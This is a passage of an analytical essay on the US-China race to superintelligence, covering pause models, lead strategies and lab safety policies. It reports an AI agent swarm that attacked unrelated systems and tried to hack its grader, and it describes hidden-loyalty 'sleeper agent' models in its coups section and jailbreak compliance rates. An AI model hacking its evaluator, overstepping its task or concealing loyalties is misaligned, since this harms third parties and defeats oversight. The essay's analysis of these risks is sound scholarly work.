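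A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for *C* from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. *W* and *C* affect the choice only through the ratio *W*/(1 + *C*), which is equivalent to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause if enmity is below about 0.39, and will pause whatever the rival does if it is below about 0.10. By raising enmity, the race framing can make a mutual pause unsustainable for two states that could otherwise have kept one.

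More uncertainty also favours pausing. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures luck, because one state always wins in their model.

### A leader that pauses alone

In the subversion region, the laggard can exploit a leader's pause and has no reason to pause too. The leader still does better to pause, because at a gap of 0.3 pausing lowers its chance of winning by only 13 percentage points and cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to under 3 percent.

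That calculation depends on the leader judging its lead correctly. If the gap were really 0.1, a laggard that raced against a paused leader would win 62 percent of the time. The size of the gap also depends on how long the pause lasts. An eight-month American lead, near the top of the 2026 estimates, would be worth 0.3 if the pause took four months but only 0.1 if it took a year. The United States could therefore risk a short pause on its own, but would need China to join a long one.

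A bigger lead can also make a joint pause harder. If *C* is 3, two equal states can stop together, but if the gap between them is 0.3, the one behind races regardless of what the leader does. Measures that hold China back would then make it safer for the US to pause alone, but they would also make China less likely to pause.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so a leader that has paused cannot respond to its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can change speed at any time. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races until it draws level, after which both can hold back together. The leader gives up its lead but can start again if the rival keeps going. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and this kind of restraint are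 stable. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about that bad, and the estimate in an older survey was a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad results. Fifteen percent lies within this range but is not itself a survey result. The researchers were also estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much riskier a racing state would be than one that had paused.

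The model's results are less sensitive to the risk of racing than they should be, because *s* sets both that risk and the speed gained by racing. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, the first threshold for equal states would rise only from 1.59 to 2.93, because the speed gain would shrink too. If the speed gain stayed at 0.15, the threshold would be 6.77. A government that thinks the risk is small but the speed gain is large therefore has much more reason to race than the published thresholds suggest.

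Both states also face the same risk when they race, but governments may not believe this. Tan adds a "saviour premium" for a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The premium is the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference the state sees between the two sides' chances of building a safe system. If Washington thought an American system had a 90 percent chance of being safe and a Chinese one 70 percent, and the loss from a disaster were five times the value of the prize, the premium would equal the value of the prize. Greater fear of disaster would then be a reason to race harder, unless Washington believed that China would stop too.

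### Whether leaders see the danger

What decides the outcome is the value of *C* that leaders believe in. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They also cite polls:

| Poll of Americans | Date | Result |
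|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 43% at least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 2023 | 61% say AI threatens humanity's future |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | 64% say nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 53% think it at least somewhat likely that AI will someday destroy humanity |
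| Pew | February 2026 | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly |

The last two come from the August 2026 post. The polls asked different questions, so they show widespread worry but not a trend. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the seven people who wrote the Roussel paper are affiliated with it.

More seriously, none of this measures *C*, which compares a disaster with the value of winning. A voter can fear extinction and still want to beat China. The polls are also all American. The evidence on Chinese leaders is much thinner, although Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, according to the August 2026 post. Roussel and colleagues' examples of government action are from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office promising to win the race. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers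 to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

AI experts take the risk more seriously. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. According to the August 2026 post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. By the post's formula, anyone who shares that estimate and thinks the harm of a disaster would be more than nine times the benefit of winning should see the race as a trust dilemma.

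One sceptical government is enough to prevent a joint pause. If one of two equal states puts *C* at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does, so the first will race too. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Their plain-language summary, *The Selfish Moratorium*, says that whether the conditions hold today is "a separate question".

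### How much verification, and who is deciding

Katzke and Futerman argue that even very imperfect verification would be enough, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether this holds depends on how far *C* is above the threshold. With equal states and *C* at 5, a state should pause if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will pause. With *C* at 2, that chance must be above about 79 percent. If leaders think the danger is only just large enough to justify stopping, they will need good evidence that the other side has stopped.

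Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because the project would need the largest data centres. They concede this would be harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with much less computing power. But today's frontier labs train their most capable models partly to sell them, so the same data centre can serve both a superintelligence project and a commercial one. Aschenbrenner argues that any agreement would be unstable in a tight race because it would be too easy to break out of.

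Treating each state as one actor overlooks conflicting interests within it, which are another obstacle to stopping. A government may prefer a joint pause while its companies prefer to race, as companies do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model once there are enough of them. A pause between states therefore has to bind the companies inside them. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face elections every four years, which rewards short-term decisions. Leaders may also value winning differently from their citizens. One reader of the August 2026 post points out that superintelligence might let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

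### Timelines and the rewards of waiting

AGI may take years to arrive, and both countries earn money from AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues include this by dividing the race into rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and each country then collects an interim return. The return is *C* for each if both are cautious (this *C* is unrelated to Roussel's), *D* for each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If countries choose a strategy once and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

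((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

If caution brings higher returns than accelerating alone before AGI arrives, cooperation is easier when AGI is further away, because those interim returns count for more. But AI companies sell what they develop, so accelerating alone may well bring higher returns, in which case cooperation is harder when AGI is further away.

The effect changes again if each country can respond to the other. Suppose both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the earlier values of *A*, *B* and *x*, and interim returns of 1 for joint caution, 0.9 for joint acceleration and 1.2 for accelerating alone, mutual caution requires these levels of shared cost:

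| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Strategies fixed in advance | Each side can retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | *c* above 3.8 | Any *c* |
| 50% | *c* above 2.2 | *c* above 1.05 |

Retaliation helps deter cheating whether AGI is near or far off, but it helps much more when AGI is far off, because there are then many rounds in which to punish a country that cheats. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the cheat may win before its rival can respond. Retaliation also requires each side to notice that the other has accelerated. Both are reasons to reach an agreement early, before AI-driven research shortens the time left to respond.

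Repeated play does not favor cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In the model, repeating the game, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

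Abraham and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Tan's, in which a larger shared catastrophe deters nobody. Tan explains that the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model can still choose whether to start a race, while those in his own face a rival that is already racing. Tan's countries are therefore in much the same position as a state in a trust dilemma that has already decided its rival is racing. The two models differ more in whether one state's restraint can still change what the other does than in how dangerous AI is.

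## Whether one dominant power would be safer than two

A state that doubts its rival will stop could try to get far enough ahead to slow down alone without losing its lead. People who recommend this expect a world led by one dominant power, preferably the United States or a group of democracies, to be safer than a world with two. Some critics object to that outcome. Others object to the attempt to reach it, which might be too dangerous even if a dominant democracy would be good to have.

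### A lead as time for safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead", say two years, so that they can give up part of it when safety requires. They might delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that they can still control their systems, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment research. With a lead of only two months, he expects nobody would dare to slow down.

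If American labs paused for six months, they would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but three quarters of an eight-month lead, and eight months is near the top of the 2026 estimates of China's lag. Working at half speed would make either lead last twice as long as a full pause. These calculations assume that China keeps its pace. Chinese labs that learn from American models would slow down too, which would make the lead last longer. Theft would shorten it, so Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discounts the American lead for the chance that China steals the leader's models.

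Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months and describes two versions of 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI. In one, the US has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them by adopting AI faster. Anthropic thinks such a close race would push labs in both countries to release models without enough testing and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

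The paper also argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers and are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model could refuse every malicious request and still pursue goals of its own.

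Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. He says the world took this path with nuclear weapons, and that no other path has been shown to work.

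Nuclear history supports this argument less than Aschenbrenner suggests. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that the American monopoly lasted only four years. During that time, Washington proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan but failed to win Soviet agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, long after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Aschenbrenner's own example of a stable agreement is the arms control of the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of weapons and could gain little by cheating.

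One precedent can't settle the matter, and superintelligence might give its owner more leverage than the bomb gave the United States in 1946. But China would also have less reason to trust the offer, because the United States would soon be strong enough to break a promise of non-interference.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

The United States has been ahead of China for years, so its behaviour is some guide to how a leader acts. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down.

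President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after CEOs called for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the idea a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium.

These reactions fit Anthropic's claim that a narrow lead makes governments reluctant to regulate. They would also fit if officials cited China as a reason not to regulate however far behind it was. Only a much longer US lead could show which explanation is right, and by then the United States would already have taken the risks of pursuing that lead.

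In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against the United States delaying alone. That is a reasonable position for a country only months ahead, but it differs from Aschenbrenner's. If the leader pauses only when its rival does, the extra time comes from the agreement, and the lead is useful mainly as leverage for getting that agreement. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, no one visibly uses the lead to slow down for safety either. The lead is still growing, whereas slowing down would normally shrink it.

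Competition among American labs also makes it hard for the United States to use a lead over China for safety. To do so, it would need a binding rule, an agreement among the labs, or a merger of the labs into one project.

Forethought could not tell whether merging the American labs would make the race more or less intense. Pooling their computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be especially valuable. But if Washington had merged the labs to beat China, a pause could be harder to defend politically, even with a longer lead. China might also respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan.

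Aschenbrenner's plan could also fail for a technical reason. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* points out that if superintelligence needed much less computing power than he expected, other countries could build it sooner, and the US government could have too little time even if it did everything he recommends.

### The risks of trying to win

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI.

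At most one side can win, so the United States could lose, and its drive for dominance could create the competitor that defeats it. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) makes a similar objection to treating AI as a national security contest.

A race makes war more likely partly because it speeds up military AI and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its forces, so both sides could expect to win.

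Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's data centres today. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's deal, because China would have the most reason to attack when the United States was clearly winning and ready to make its offer. Aschenbrenner recognises the danger and hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch attack.

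Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead would reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing for the lead takes time and money away from safety research, and that the secrecy it encourages makes public debate harder. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. How the United States uses a lead will depend on who is in government at the time.

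These objections are strongest against an all-out race. Better security at American labs, for example, would preserve the US lead without making anyone develop AI faster. But China may not see a slower American strategy as less hostile. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who regard both the calls to slow down and the refusals as attempts to contain China.

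Rendall and colleagues would rather have the United States share its safety research, since no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share without giving away an advantage. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. For instance, training models on human feedback improved alignment and was essential for making early AI assistants useful.

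### Unchecked power in the winning country

The moral case for an American lead is largely about repression. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by needing people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader could make a dictatorship permanent.

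An American lead would do little to prevent this inside China. Even on Anthropic's favourable timeline, China gets 2028-level AI by 2029 or 2030, and it already has surveillance technology. The lead would do more to limit what China could impose on other countries or sell to their governments.

The same mechanism threatens democracies, since AI workers loyal to a small group could help it stage a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the head of a lab could have AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until one controlled military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. A plotter might need to control only part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces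 from intervening.

Forethought considers this risk significantly higher with only one frontier project. Staff at a rival lab have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it, and competition pushes labs to sell their best models instead of keeping them. A single project would also work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Legal checks could replace some of these protections, but whoever ran the project could abandon those checks more easily than they could escape competition.

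The merger that would make it easiest to use a national lead to improve safety would therefore also make a coup easier. If the winning country dominated all others, the plotters could end up ruling the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next. That project might share its power with elected leaders or other countries, or it might refuse to.

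Having several projects reduces some of this danger, as *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues, but wide access creates a different one. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that models that are good at hacking will spread quickly, which would reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important infrastructure. Forethought proposes safeguards meant to address both problems, including independent audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A leading project might also have to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. These sales would limit its lead over domestic rivals, but would also give China more places to steal the models from.

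### What a second power would change

With two comparable powers, neither could dictate to the other, and if one political system failed, the other would remain. Suppose each system had an independent 20 percent chance of falling under a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship. The chance that both would fall is 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single system. But one accident could endanger everyone. If each power had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one such failure would be 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single power.

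In practice, the risks in the two countries are linked. Espionage could spread a flawed model from one country to the other, and a safety method that worked in one could protect both. China is already a one-party state, so people seeking refuge from dictatorship would depend mostly on the United States remaining free, and only those who could get there would benefit.

Two powers would also find it easier to make an agreement than five. If each party had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two would hold 81 percent of the time and one among five only 59 percent. Five parties would also have ten relationships to monitor instead of one. Drexel argues that even bitter rivals can build controls when these serve their interests, as the Americans and Soviets did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This advantage could fade if, as Rendall and colleagues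 expect, better algorithms eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The main drawback of a two-power world is that the rivalry might never end. A 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to 26 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a century. Rendall and colleagues think states overlook this cumulative risk with nuclear weapons, behaving as if deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far.

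Rivalry would also give both sides reasons to automate their armed forces. Forethought warns that military competition could lead countries to deploy robots hastily, before anyone has decided whether the robots should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict. A two-power world could therefore increase the risk of a coup in each country while making it harder for the plotters to take over the world.

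Third countries might suffer most from a rivalry between two powers. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war but backed opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam and Angola. With AI, the United States and China could fight by launching cyberattacks on other countries' infrastructure or arming local allies with autonomous weapons. A single dominant power could suppress such conflicts, but those countries might then have nobody to help them resist it.

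### Disagreements about facts and about values

A simple comparison separates the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose that pursuing a large lead lowers the probability of losing control of AI by *a* and raises the probability of permanent dictatorship by *b*. If dictatorship would be *v* times as bad as losing control, and nothing else changes, the lead is worth pursuing when

*a* > *bv*.

Suppose one power's lead would lower the chance of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of dictatorship by 10. The lead would then be worth pursuing only if dictatorship would be less than half as bad as losing control.

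The values of *a* and *b* are questions of fact. Aschenbrenner thinks *a* is large, because a lead buys time for safety. Rendall and colleagues think racing increases the danger, which would make *a* negative. Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western labs would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That judgement depends partly on its estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which limits how much any lead could reduce that risk. Forethought calls its conclusion very uncertain and says a higher risk of AI takeover could reverse it.

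The comparison also depends on how long a lead would last. Drexel thinks neither country is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead. A short lead would give its holder little time to work on safety, but also less opportunity to entrench its power.

Evidence cannot settle *v*, which depends on how bad one thinks dictatorship would be and who the dictator is. Someone who fears Chinese rule far more than an American dictatorship may accept a higher *b* at home in exchange for a lower chance of Chinese domination. People in Beijing could make the same argument with the countries reversed.

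Supporters of a lead also differ over how much power the winner should have. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* contrasts Bostrom's standard of complete world domination with Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority". Under Amodei's version, the winner would also share some of AI's benefits to win over other countries, and China could remain intact as a weaker power.

Aschenbrenner's defence of democracy is an argument for that restraint. He writes, "I don't know what the right values are", and trusts competition, experiment and the correction of errors to find them. A world with one centre of power would have less of all three, even if that centre were a democracy. His promise not to interfere in China's affairs would preserve some of them, but only as long as the winner chose to keep the promise.

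## How the race framing shapes what AI companies do

American AI companies largely decide for themselves when to train a frontier model and how long to test it. Many cite China when they explain those choices or ask the government for help. But an American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab, so a company that says it can't slow down because of China may be more worried about a domestic rival.

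### A reason to build at all

People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe need a reason to build it anyway. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, then built one of its main competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

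The threat from China may be a reason for the American industry to keep developing AI, but Amodei's own figures weaken it as a reason for Anthropic or any other single company to do so. He says that only a few months usually separate the American labs from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If one of those labs stopped, the others would still be ahead of China.

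Amodei relies on a strategy he calls a race to the top. A careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods that others adopt, and its reputation attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

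Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run its race to the top on safety, and that it draws other companies into both races. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he thinks, the race to the top isn't worth the race to superintelligence. In most of the race models, an extra competitor adds risk. But the models can't settle this dispute, because they leave out the effect Amodei is counting on, which is that one competitor can make the others more careful.

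OpenAI was using China to justify its work as early as 2017, when Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker first reported the episode, and the journalist Yi-Ling Liu retells it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2026, there is still little public evidence that the Chinese state is running such a project.

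### Lobbying for opposite policies

Liu's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about technology companies as power brokers in the US-China race. They trace how the industry has used the race to ask for military contracts, lighter regulation and export controls. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

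Companies cited China to argue against regulation before large language models became popular. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran advertisements urging Americans to protect their competitive edge over China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan and tied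 every request to China, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

Defence companies had more direct reasons to stress the threat. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The request might have grown without their lobbying, since AI was improving quickly.

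The chip companies and the labs disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, and Mowshowitz lists three such bills that Amodei supports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, similarly defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

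Each position suits the business of the company that holds it. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and Nvidia would like to sell to them. But the two sides also disagree about AI itself. If AGI is close and the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage, denying China chips makes sense. If AGI is far off, market share matters more, and restrictions may push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Liu accepts that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it, and an argument that benefits a company may still be true.

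Liu's article is also connected to the dispute through the main funder of its publisher, Transformer. That foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and CSET and has close links with Anthropic. Liu discloses this and names all three organisations among those that spread the idea of a race to AGI, so these ties don't seem to have protected them from criticism.

AI companies can invoke the race with China and still support some rules. In May 2026 the leading labs were still arguing that conflicting state laws would slow them down against China, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That same week OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill. State laws on frontier AI had begun to look alike, which made them easier to comply with. Amodei now wants any federal safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

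Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority. But in November 2026 Brockman and Altman also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

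### Safety policies that loosen when rivals do

Frontier labs publish policies describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, the company added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, OpenAI promised to:

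- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI.

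Anthropic's earlier policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

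OpenAI's clause depends on a rival releasing a dangerous system, which outsiders can observe, whereas Anthropic's depends on its own judgement of whether it leads. That is harder to check because labs keep some of their best models private. By Amodei's figure, American labs are a few months apart, so the lead could also change hands often.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This argument is most convincing for misuse, because safeguards on Claude will not prevent a biological attack if anyone can use a rival's model to help design the weapon. It is less convincing for loss of control. Every badly controlled system is a separate danger, so a second lab that skips precautions adds to the risk even if the first has already skipped them.

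Conditional promises can also lower standards step by step. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 9, 8 and 5 out of 10. If the two more careful labs each promise only to stay ahead of the least careful one, both could drop to just above 5 and still keep their promises. On its own, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival would allow this. OpenAI's limit on overall risk would be the barrier, but that limit may weaken once a rival has released a dangerous model, because any further loosening would then look like a small addition to the existing risk.

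### Chinese rivals or American ones

Neither company's clause is specifically about China, and a strong Chinese model could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as a strong American model could. Companies rarely say which competitors they fear, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

A lab that extends its testing by a few weeks risks much more of its lead over American competitors than of its lead over Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead over an American lab, but between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese one. The Decoder cited reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind throughout that period. An extra month of testing would seldom have ended the United States' lead, though it might have let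 another American lab release first.

Sales also suggest that the companies taking customers from Anthropic when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 were American. At the World Economic Forum in Davos a month earlier, Amodei said that Anthropic had almost never lost a contract with a business customer to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest (2026). He was arguing for chip controls at the time, and the claim may be less true now that American companies have adopted more Chinese open-weight models, but the inference holds if the claim was even roughly accurate when he made it.

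Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and says that regulation restrains neither. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to AGI is the one among companies. Amodei comes close to agreeing when he blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for worsening the dangers of AI.

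Former employees and safety researchers have also criticised the companies for treating one another's progress as a reason to move faster. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some argued it had pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest. Many employees who stayed may see things differently.

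Competition with China has more influence on whether American labs stop development than on when they release a model. For decisions that take weeks, like a release date, commercial rivalry at home is the more likely pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. If every American lab paused for several years, Chinese labs would have time to catch up, even if the American labs trusted each other.

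Chinese labs' behaviour suggests that developers can neglect safety reporting without believing in a race to superintelligence. Anthropic pointed out that only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety test results by 2025. Yet Liu finds the idea of a decisive race much weaker in China, where officials treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. Shortages of money and computing power, and pressure to release open models quickly, could explain some of the gap in reporting.

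The count covers only published results, and a lab may test a model without publishing what it finds. American labs also publish partly because of the law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers care less about safety, but it does mean American labs have little information about whether Chinese labs match their precautions.

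### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He compared alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026, an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

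Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors much faster. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His reasoning matched the models of when states should stop racing, in which a higher perceived risk of disaster makes mutual restraint more attractive.

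His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, including China, while keeping export controls on chips.

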